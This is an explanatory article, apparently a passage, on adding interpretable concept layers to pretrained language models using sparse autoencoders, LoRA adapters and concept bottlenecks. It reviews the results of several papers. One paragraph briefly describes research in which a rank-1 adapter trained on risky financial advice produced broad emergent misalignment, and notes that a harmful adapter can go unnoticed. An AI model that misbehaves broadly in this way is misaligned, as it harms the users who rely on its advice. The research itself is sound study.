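# Adding interpretable concept layers to pretrained language models through low-rank adaptation

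## What a concept layer and a low-rank adapter are

A concept layer is a set of units inside a language model, each representing an idea that a person can name, such as "legal language" or "animal". Some or all of the model's prediction is computed through these units. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to retrain a finished model with relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Researchers can therefore add a concept layer to a pretrained model without repeating the expensive pretraining. The base model is the model before these additions, and the adapted model is the model with its adapter and concept layer in place.

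People want a concept layer because a language model computes with long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers have no stable meaning. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers and find that it detects French text or an angry tone. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows only that the information can be decoded. The model may make its prediction without using it. If a unit is on the prediction path, a researcher can run a stronger test by setting it to a chosen value, which is called an intervention, and checking whether the output changes.

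### From a hidden state to a loss

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. At each position it computes a hidden state, a vector that summarises the token and its context. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this section uses a toy one with two, h = (1, 2), to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

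The output head is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, its raw score, is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "cat", "dog" and "car", with rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). For the hidden state (1, 2), the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

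Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If "cat" came next, the loss here is 0.41 nats, and if "car" did, it is 2.41. Training averages this loss over many positions. The loss gap is the increase in that average from inserting a concept layer. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token has fallen by about 10%.

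KL divergence compares two models' whole distributions instead of scoring one model against the text. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probability. Suppose an adapted model still gives "cat" 0.665 but swaps the probabilities of the other two words, so that "car" rises from 0.090 to 0.245. When the next word is "cat", the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.15 nats.

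That small example shows the difference between capability retention and behavioural agreement, which are easy to confuse. Capability retention is how much of the base model's task score the adapted model keeps, even if its answers change. Behavioural agreement is how often, or how closely, the adapted model gives the same output as the base model on the same input.

### Concept bottleneck models

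Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the basic design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function predicts concept values c from the input x, and another computes the output y from those concepts alone (x → c → y). They tested the design on images, using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to classify birds into 200 species.

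Training needs examples with both concept labels and final answers, and it uses two losses. The concept loss penalises predicted concepts that differ from the annotators' labels, and the prediction loss penalises a wrong final answer. Koh and colleagues tried training the two functions separately, one after the other, and jointly on the prediction loss plus λ times the concept loss.

This example of a linear second step uses the same three-token vocabulary, the text "The child was stroking the", three concepts, and invented weights. Each cell is a concept's value multiplied by its weight for that token.

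| Concept | Value | "cat" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 |
| indoors | 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| vehicle | 0.1 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| **Logit** | | **2.5** | **1.7** | **−1.4** |

Softmax turns these logits into 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. Since every logit is a plain sum, a reader can see that "cat" has a higher logit than "dog" only because of the "indoors" unit. If that unit is set to 0, both logits become 1.7 and both words get a probability of 0.48.

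Suppose the annotators marked the text as animal, indoors and not vehicle, and the next word was "cat". The prediction loss is 0.39 nats, and the concept loss, summed over three yes-or-no labels, is 0.43. At λ = 1, the concept loss makes up more than half of the joint loss. At λ = 0.01, it makes up only about 1%, so training can change what "indoors" represents to whatever helps the prediction.

Something like this happened in the x-ray experiments, where Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with λ = 0.01 and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. In models that had learned the concepts properly, correcting two of them cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Adding the bottleneck did not make x-ray predictions less accurate, with an error of 0.418 for a joint model against 0.441 for an ordinary network,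 but it raised the share of birds whose species was misidentified from 17.5% to 19.9%.

The second step is often linear, but this is not part of the definition. Koh and colleagues used a linear layer for birds and a small three-layer network for x-rays. Interventions worked less well when they used a linear layer for x-rays too, and they could not explain why. A linear layer is a natural choice in a language model because the output head is already linear.

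The design still has two problems when used in language models. The first is leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond its label. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several papers that found it. The second is that no fixed list of concepts covers everything that determines which of thousands of possible tokens comes next. Designers therefore often add a residual channel, which is any path that carries information to the output without passing through named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already noted that if a side path may also carry information about bone spurs, nobody can cleanly intervene on the bone-spur unit. Madsen and colleagues describe a later variant for generative models that tries to reduce this problem. It keeps a channel of unnamed units next to the named ones and adds a loss that pushes the two sets of directions to be orthogonal.

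### Sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck starts from a list of ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no list and no labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active units out of a very large number, then rebuilds the hidden state from them. For a hidden state x, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where z holds the unit values, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. The matrix W_enc has far more rows than x has entries, so without some restriction the network could copy x in any number of meaningless ways. The sparsity rule, σ together with any penalty on z, supplies the restriction.

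*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. If five units score 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.5 and 0.9 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3.1 and 1.5, and the reconstruction is 3.1 times the second column of W_dec plus 1.5 times the fourth, plus b. An older rule sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the active values. That penalty also shrinks values that should be large, which is one reason Gao and colleagues dropped it. A third rule, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each unit and sets scores below it to zero.

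Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million units on hidden states from GPT-4. In large SAEs, many units stop firing during training and are then called dead. Up to 90% of units died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. After they changed the starting weights and added a loss to revive dead units, 7% were dead in the largest SAE.

After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a unit fires and proposes a label. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory behind SAEs, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the units only as candidates for the model's real features, because the researcher chooses how many units there are. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore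 weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model itself uses.

Researchers usually run an SAE alongside a model to analyze its hidden states. The SAE becomes a concept layer when its reconstruction x̂ replaces the hidden state x as the only input to the later layers. This replacement discards information. When Gao and colleagues tried it in GPT-4, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Adding the error x − x̂ back would restore the original prediction exactly, but it would also create a residual channel carrying everything the SAE failed to capture.

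### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, began from a guess about what happens when training adapts a pretrained model to a new task. Full fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where the change ΔW is as large as W₀ itself. Hu and colleagues supposed that ΔW needs only a few independent directions, in other words that it has low rank. A matrix of rank r is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so they froze W₀ and trained only the two factors:

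h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to the d entries of the output. A constant α, divided by r, scales the added term.

At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the model computes exactly what the base model computes. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B contains the factor Ax and the gradient for A contains the factor B. With A random, B changes at the first step, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero.

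This guarantee covers only the adapter. Replacing a hidden state with an SAE reconstruction makes the model differ from the base model before training begins, and the adapter then has to be trained to compensate for what the replacement lost.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 weights each, 131,072 in all, or 0.78% of the original. For a d by d matrix, the fraction is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank it falls as models get wider. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer at rank 4. This reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

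An update this small may be enough to match full fine-tuning because training after the pretraining stage uses far less data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what can be learned from a gigabit or a megabit of examples. The lab found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute, according to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the result, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*. Even when the two methods score equally, the resulting models can differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found that their structure was very different.

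To run the adapted model, an engineer can add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, so the adapted matrices run at the same speed as the originals. Subtracting BA later recovers W₀, up to rounding error. This is an advantage over full fine-tuning for anyone who has not kept a copy of the original weights.

A removable adapter can still do harm while it is in place, and nobody will remove it if they haven't noticed its bad effects. A small adapter can also have a large effect, because rank limits how many directions an update can use but not how strongly it uses them. Earlier researchers used a single rank-1 adapter to demonstrate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it misbehave much more widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines how robust that effect is, using the same kind of setup on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper freezes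 the base weights and trains one rank-1 adapter, with α set to 256, on a dataset of risky financial advice. On a 4096 by 4096 matrix, such an adapter would have 8,192 weights.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) points out that LoRA and similar methods adapt a model to a task without exposing any variable that a person could audit. The concept layer has to provide those variables, and the adapter only helps the rest of the model work with that layer.

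### What should give way

Researchers disagree about whether to change the language model or the concept layer when the two do not fit each other. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), freeze it, and train LoRA weights to bring the model's predictions back towards those of the base model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, train the model together with a layer of named concepts. Others would keep the original weights, because changing them may break applications already built on the model. An ordinary SAE leaves all of those weights unchanged. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, share the concern about existing applications but change some of the weights. Their concept layer has no trained weights of its own, and they freeze everything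 before it and briefly retrain the layers after it. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs build concepts in during pretraining instead of adding them later, as in their model Steerling-8B. They argue that people can rely on an explanation of a model only if the model was trained to make that explanation reliable.

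## Adapting a model to a sparse autoencoder

When an SAE replaces a hidden state, the model predicts less well, and most researchers have responded by building better SAEs. Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and used low-rank adapters to change the model. Their results are the strongest case for this approach. On models of up to 27 billion parameters, training on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the loss gap. But with the SAE in place, the adapted model still scored below the base model on general tests of knowledge and common sense. Nobody had labelled the SAE's units in advance, either.

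### Training the adapter

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a base model and an SAE already trained on the hidden states after one of its layers, and freeze both.
2. Insert the SAE after that layer, so that later layers receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of the hidden state x.
3. Add low-rank matrices to the attention sublayers, which move information between positions in the text, and to the MLP sublayers, which process each position separately.
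4. Run each training text through the base model without the SAE, which gives a next-token distribution y, and through the adapted model with the SAE in place, which gives ŷ.
5. Update only the low-rank matrices, so as to reduce the KL divergence between ŷ and y.

The last step protects the base model's behaviour. In the earlier toy model, "car" had a probability of 0.090. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the hidden state (1, 2) as (1.2, 1.5). The logits for "cat", "dog" and "car" become 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and the probabilities become 0.437, 0.324 and 0.240. If the next word in the training text is "car", ordinary training on prediction loss would push the probability of "car" above 0.240. Training on KL divergence lowers it towards 0.090, because the target is the base model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

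The training text therefore supplies only contexts and needs no labels. An adapter trained on ordinary loss could lower that loss by learning patterns specific to the training corpus. The KL objective, by contrast, reaches its minimum of zero only when the adapted model's probabilities exactly match the base model's.

Researchers use the same objective after other changes to a model's internals. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a rank-8 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose attention is restricted to selected parts of a long document. The adapter learns to match the unmodified model's distribution over the full vocabulary. Training takes 300 steps, each using four 64,000-token documents.

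The protection is limited because the objective covers only the kinds of text used in training and compares the two models only while the SAE is in place. It does not control how the adapted model behaves without the SAE.

### Which layers can change

Chen and colleagues could adapt every layer before and after a TopK SAE, but only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE, because the two kinds of SAE limit the number of active units in different ways.

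With JumpReLU's thresholds, the number of active units depends on the hidden state. If every threshold is 1, the five scores used earlier (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.5 and 0.9) give two active units. If an adapter in an earlier layer shifts the hidden state so that 0.9 becomes 1.1, a third unit switches on. More active units usually give a better reconstruction, which lowers the KL divergence, and the objective has no penalty for the extra unit. Training could therefore close the loss gap by making the SAE less sparse, and so harder to read. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes this as a way for adapters to "cheat".

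A TopK SAE with k = 2 always keeps exactly two units active, however much the scores change. An adapter before the SAE can therefore help only by producing hidden states that two units can represent more accurately.

This freedom matters because an adapter placed after the SAE receives only what has passed through the reconstruction. It can correct a regular distortion, such as values that are always too small, but it cannot recover information that the SAE discarded. An adapter before the SAE can change the hidden state so that the SAE discards less. But the SAE's units then receive hidden states that differ from those the SAE was trained on, so a label based on the base model's activity may no longer fit.

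### How much of the loss gap closes

For their main measurements, Chen and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models. They adapted only the layers after the SAE, training on 15 million random tokens from the Pile, a public text corpus, and measured the loss on another million. They varied the number of active units, the total number of units, the layer, the adapter's rank and the size of the model.

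The adapter closed 30% to 55% of the gap across all settings, leaving final gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats, depending on the SAE. The smallest gap is nearly unnoticeable, with the typical probability of the correct token about 1% below the base model's, but the largest is substantial, at about 16% below.

The improvement was largest for SAEs with few active units, SAEs with fewer units in total, and larger language models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these cases improved more because they started with larger gaps. Higher ranks reliably lowered the loss, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped, so 55% is probably not the maximum.

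The improvement was also uneven across tokens. With the SAE in place, adaptation lowered the average loss but raised the loss on 37% of 15 million validation tokens. Most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat.

An adapter on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction obtained by adapting all the later layers, and single-layer adapters further away did worse. This suggests that much of the damage is a fairly simple distortion that one layer can undo.

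Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is about ten million times faster than training a model and its SAEs together from scratch, as earlier work proposed. They divide the 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B by the 15 million used in their method, which gives 400,000, then divide by 0.03 because they trained at most 3% of the parameters. Dividing by 0.03 exaggerates the reduction in computing time, since every training step still runs the whole model, including its frozen weights.

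### Comparison with end-to-end SAEs

The main alternative at the time changed how the SAE was trained and kept the language model frozen. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary SAEs learn to reconstruct everything in a hidden state, including patterns that hardly affect the model's predictions. Its end-to-end SAE is trained to minimize the KL divergence from the base model's predictions, plus a penalty on active units.

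On GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active units per token to keep the loss gap near 0.145 nats, and an end-to-end SAE needed about 28. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train and reconstructed the hidden states of later layers much less accurately. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different units. Braun and colleagues inferred that such an SAE may reach the right prediction through a different computation than the base model, so they tested a version with an extra loss that keeps later hidden states close to the originals. This version needed about 37 active units per token for a gap of 0.125 nats, and its units were stable across runs.

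Chen and colleagues compared adapting a model to an ordinary TopK SAE with training an SAE end-to-end on an unadapted model. Both SAEs kept 64 units active. After each tenth of the ordinary SAE's training, they adapted the model to the latest version of the SAE, using rank-64 adapters on all layers. The table gives the hours each method needed to reach a given loss with the SAE inserted in the model.

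| Model | Loss (nats) | SAE and LoRA | End-to-end SAE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.59 | 12 | 79 | 7 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 12 | 148 | 12 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 | 20 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55–2.57 | 12–107 | not reached | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 | 10 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.72 | 12 | 113 | 9 times |
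| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.71 | 19 | 135 | 7 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 | 2 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67–2.70 | not reached | 156–213 | – |

On Gemma, the adapted model trained faster than the end-to-end SAE and ended with a lower loss. On Llama, it was faster down to 2.70 nats, but the end-to-end SAE reached 2.67 when given nine days of training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their end-to-end SAEs may still have been improving after more than a week, and that tuning the learning rate, which they did not do, might have made those SAEs train faster. The speed-ups therefore apply to this set-up and may be smaller against a better-tuned end-to-end SAE.

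Braun and colleagues' concern that training could lead to a different computation also applies to adapters, which have the same KL objective. Chen and colleagues tested for this on 500,000 tokens by comparing the hidden states after the SAE with those of the base model. Adaptation brought them slightly closer in both distance and direction. This is reassuring, but an average over hidden states cannot show that the model computes any particular answer in the same way.

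### Several SAEs in one model

Tracing a prediction from unit to unit through the model requires SAEs at several layers. Each SAE after the first then receives hidden states that earlier SAEs have distorted, and the errors build up.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, a public set of TopK SAEs with 131,072 units each, of which 50 are active. With five SAEs inserted and no adapter, the model's loss was almost 10 nats, worse than that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. The researchers then trained adapters on 15 million tokens with all the SAEs in place.

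Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, makes these losses easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| SAEs in place | Loss before | Loss after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3.55 | 2.45 | 34.8 | 11.6 |
| Seven | 7.83 | 2.78 | 2,515 | 16.1 |

These figures are total losses, so part of each would remain even without an SAE. The adapted model had a lower loss with three SAEs than the unadapted model had with one. With seven SAEs, adaptation turned a useless model into one that predicts text reasonably well.

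That is the paper's clearest practical gain, because earlier work on tracing predictions through SAEs had to add the reconstruction errors back as extra terms, called residual channels. A model that works without them would allow a cleaner trace, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the traces become more accurate.

### Scores on general tests

A lower loss does not guarantee better answers, so Chen and colleagues also ran the models on standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and in HellaSwag the model must choose the sensible continuation of a short text. The scores are percentages, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

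| Model and test | Base, no SAE | Adapted, SAE removed | Base with SAE | Adapted with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 56.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

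Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation does not harm general capability, based on comparing the adapted and base models with the SAE removed from both and with it inserted in both. For anyone who wants to use the concept layer, the relevant comparison is between the adapted model with its SAE and the base model without one. In that comparison, the adapted model scores lower in all six rows, by 0.8 to 4.3 points. Adaptation recovered between 26% and 45% of the performance lost by inserting the SAE.

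Even with the SAE removed, the results are less favourable than "no harm". Five of the six scores rose, but by amounts small enough to be chance. The one fall, from 70.0 to 68.8 on MMLU for the 9-billion-parameter model, is the largest of the six changes relative to its error.

The third test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues used one multiple-choice score and three scores for word overlap with reference answers. With the SAE in place, adaptation raised all four scores on the two smaller models. On the 27-billion-parameter model, it raised the multiple-choice score from 30.2 to 31.5, but all three overlap scores fell, one of them from 41.0 to 38.3. With the SAE removed, ten of the twelve scores across the three models rose. The standard errors are about 1.6 points, so most of these changes, taken individually, could be noise.

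### Scores for the SAE itself

Chen and colleagues also tested whether adaptation makes the SAE's units more useful. They used SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs, to compare Gemma-2-2B with and without rank-64 adapters on all layers, with a TopK SAE in use in both cases. The choice of layers matters because adapting only those after the SAE would have left its units' values, and any scores based on them, unchanged.

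One SAEBench test switches off the units most associated with a misleading clue, such as a person's gender in a classifier meant to detect their profession, and measures how much the classifier improves. The best score across seven settings, which differ in how many units are switched off, rose from 0.448 to 0.526. Most of the gain came with 100 units off, where the score rose from 0.400 to 0.526. The average over the other six settings rose only from 0.271 to 0.279.

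Another test switches off the units linked to one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category loses accuracy. Scores on this test improved more consistently, rising at all seven settings and from 0.111 to 0.145 on average. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative unit rose from 0.732 to 0.760. A language model's rating of how easy the units are to explain stayed almost the same, at 0.830 against 0.832. So adaptation seems to have made some units more selective without making them easier to understand.

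The steering experiment is an intervention on what the model writes. Chen and colleagues chose four SAE units, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and strengthened each unit's direction v in the hidden state:

x → x + α(x · v)v

The formula changes the hidden state directly and contains no reconstruction, so these scores appear to come from models without the SAE in place. The researchers tuned α for each model and measured how much more likely texts about the topic became, on a scale where the original log-likelihoods run from 0 to 100. Steering the adapted model raised that likelihood by between 0.44 and 2.50 points more than steering the base model did. Unrelated texts, such as recipes and law, did not clearly become more likely. The paper's 90% intervals distinguish the gains from zero, but the gains are small and come from only four units out of thousands.

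### Repairing the SAE instead

Karvonen replied two months later that the same improvement is possible without changing the model. He fine-tuned an ordinary SAE on the KL divergence together with the reconstruction error. This took only 15 to 25 million tokens and reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50%.

In a direct comparison on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. The lead over all-layer adapters is uncertain because Karvonen used rank 16, while Chen and colleagues used rank 64 in their timing comparison and found that higher ranks helped.

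Karvonen's stronger finding is that adding another correction after fine-tuning the SAE brought little further gain. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights achieved more than half the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. He concludes that SAEs trained only on reconstruction share a simple error that several methods can correct.

This weakens one of Chen and colleagues' explanations. They suggested that adapting the model is fast because training can improve a whole model in many more ways than it can improve an SAE. If two directions in the SAE's weights are enough for much of the repair, the size of the search space is unlikely to be the main reason. Their finding that adapting a single layer gives 88% of the improvement also suggests this.

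Fine-tuning with Karvonen's method improved some SAEBench scores and lowered others, depending on the type of SAE. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several of those tests despite having a similar loss. A small loss gap therefore doesn't reliably show that the units are useful.

For a single TopK SAE, there is now little reason to adapt the model if briefly fine-tuning the SAE gives the same loss as adapting the model. The case for adapting the model is stronger when several SAEs are used at once, a setting Karvonen did not test.

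### A model that keeps the adapter and loses the SAE

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used the same training recipe with a different goal, which was to improve the mathematical reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model cheaply. They trained an SAE on one model's hidden states, inserted it frozen into a target model, and trained low-rank adapters on the KL divergence. They removed the SAE before testing, so all their scores are for models without a concept layer.

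The average score on six tests of mathematics and science rose from 41.2% to 47.3%, close to the 48.2% of a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training cost about one dollar. When the researchers trained the SAE on the target model itself, the average was 48.1%.

These gains are hard to explain because the KL objective rewards the model for behaving as it did before and does not directly encourage better mathematics. Wang and colleagues argue that the SAE isolates reasoning features and that training passes them to the model. Their data offer limited support for this. They counted the units in each layer that fire only on the markers around the model's reasoning. The layer with the best score, 49.4%, had no such units, and the layer with the most had five and scored 47.7%.

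The control experiment does not isolate the effect of the SAE either. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers gave 39.0%, but it used a different training loss from the main method and had no SAE. The tests are also small. Two have 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

The experiment shows that an adapter trained with the KL objective to preserve a model's predictions with an SAE in place can considerably change the model's answers once the SAE is removed. The change was an improvement here, whatever its cause, but the objective doesn't guarantee one.

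### What it costs to have no labels

All these methods start with unnamed units. Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation for each unit from the five passages on which it was most active, then had a second model use the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other passages. They did this for about 200 sampled units per SAE. The seven Llama Scope SAEs together have 917,504 units. Researchers are still working on cheaper and better explanations. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and trained to put SAE features into words.

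In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) fine-tuned clinical models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. These models can learn from documentation artefacts, such as templates and separators, that have nothing to do with the patient. Mu and Chen used an SAE to find units for these artefacts and subtracted them from the hidden state during training, so the models' predictions depended on how the units were labelled.

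The method shares only its aim with low-rank adaptation. Mu and Chen froze the layers up to the SAE and trained the layers above it without low-rank matrices. They trained the model to predict deaths correctly, not to stay close to a base model. They also kept the rest of the hidden state, including everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so most of the information still travels through a residual channel. Their results don't test LoRA or the preservation of a model's behaviour, but they are evidence on whether labels made afterwards are good enough to use.

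Each SAE had 8,192 units. For every unit that ever fired, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label what the unit represented, based on the ten passages that activated it most. They ran this three times, with no clinician checking the labels, and subtracted a unit only if all three runs labelled it an artefact unrelated to mortality. Of the units labelled an artefact in at least one run, only 44% to 51% were labelled an artefact in all three.

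The labels that passed were informative. Subtracting artefact units improved the predictions of one clinical model, while subtracting the same number of mortality-related units made them worse. In one of the main configurations, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose from 83.2% to 85.8% when artefact units were subtracted. But with a different model and type of SAE, it fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.4%.

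Labelling units after training also means that the user cannot choose which concepts the SAE learns, and more computing power does not change this. If an auditor needs a unit for a particular idea, the SAE may have none, or it may have split the idea among several narrower units. Adapting the language model cannot add the missing unit, because the SAE stays frozen.

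## Training a model to predict through named concepts

An auditor who needs a unit for a particular idea can train the model to compute that idea. Sun and colleagues did this with Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs), presented at ICLR in 2025. Their text classifiers use hundreds of named concepts and are about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models. Their text generators let a user change the topic or tone by setting one unit, but most have only 2 to 14 named concepts. The concept labels are the weak point, because the classifiers match fine-tuned models only when those labels already contain the right answer.

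### From human labels to automatic ones

Having experts label every training example for every concept is expensive. Two systems from 2023 used language models to do some of this work for text. C³M started from concepts that people had annotated, added others that ChatGPT proposed and labelled, and trained a concept layer on GPT-2 or BERT. Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs) used GPT-4 instead of a trained concept layer to score each text on each concept, and a linear layer computed the answer from the scores.

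Neither system scales easily. A TBM needs several GPT-4 queries for every new text, and Sun and colleagues report that this limited its use to 250 texts from a dataset. C³M depends on existing human annotations. Labelling DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries, for 476 concepts would take 267 million queries. Neither system can generate text, which Sun and colleagues consider the most important limit.

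### How the classifier works

A CB-LLM classifier consists of a pretrained backbone, such as RoBERTa, followed by a concept layer and a linear output layer. Sun and colleagues build it in five steps.

1. They ask ChatGPT once per class for features typical of that class. The prompt for negative film reviews gives four examples written by people, such as "Uninteresting cinematography", and asks for 100 more.
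2. They score every text x on every concept c. A sentence embedding model E turns the text and the concept's name into vectors, and the score is their dot product: S(x) = [E(c₁)·E(x), …, E(c_k)·E(x)].
3. They correct the scores, using the class label of each text, to get S′(x).
4. They train the backbone's weights θ₁ and the concept layer's weights θ₂ together, so that the k unit values match the corrected scores. Training maximises the average of Sim(f_CBL(f_LM(x; θ₁); θ₂), S′(x)), where f_LM is the backbone and f_CBL is the concept layer. Sim is a form of cosine similarity that cubes the values first, which gives large scores more weight.
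5. They set negative unit values to zero, which gives A⁺(x), and train the output layer to predict the class y. Training minimises the average cross-entropy between WA⁺(x) + b and y, plus a penalty λR(W).

The penalty in the last step is

R(W) = α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α)½‖W‖₂²

with λ = 0.0007 and α = 0.99. Nearly all of it falls on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts and a person has less to read. Sun and colleagues discard negative unit values because their meaning is ambiguous. A negative value for "Outstanding service" could mean that a review doesn't mention the service or that the service was bad.

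The embedding model scored all of DBpedia in 1.7 hours, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of the texts. Per text, the embedding model was about 3,000 times faster. Training then took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning on Yelp and DBpedia, the two largest datasets, and about 50% longer on AG News.

### The correction uses the answer

ChatGPT wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, so every concept c belongs to one class, M(c). The correction in step 3 keeps a score only if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's own class:

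S′(x)ᵢ = S(x)ᵢ if S(x)ᵢ > 0 and M(cᵢ) = y, and 0 otherwise

Sun and colleagues justify this by noting that embedding scores do not always agree with human judgement, and that a concept layer trained on wrong scores will learn the mistakes. They can use the class lists to remove many of these mistakes without querying ChatGPT again.

But the rule also removes scores that were right. One of their examples is a negative restaurant review that praises the lobster tails and complains about the price. With invented scores, the correction would treat such a review like this:

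| Concept | Class list | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rude staff | negative | −0.1 | 0 |
| Amazing flavors | positive | 0.6 | 0 |

The concept "amazing flavors" describes the review correctly, but its target is now zero. The non-zero targets all come from one class's list, so they identify the text's class. Training the concept layer to match them therefore partly trains it to classify.

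The test is still fair because the finished model receives only the text. But if the correction raises accuracy, the units may have become better at detecting their concepts, or just better at signalling the class. Replacing the concept names with meaningless ones, while keeping the same number of names for each class, would help separate these explanations.

### Accuracy with and without the correction

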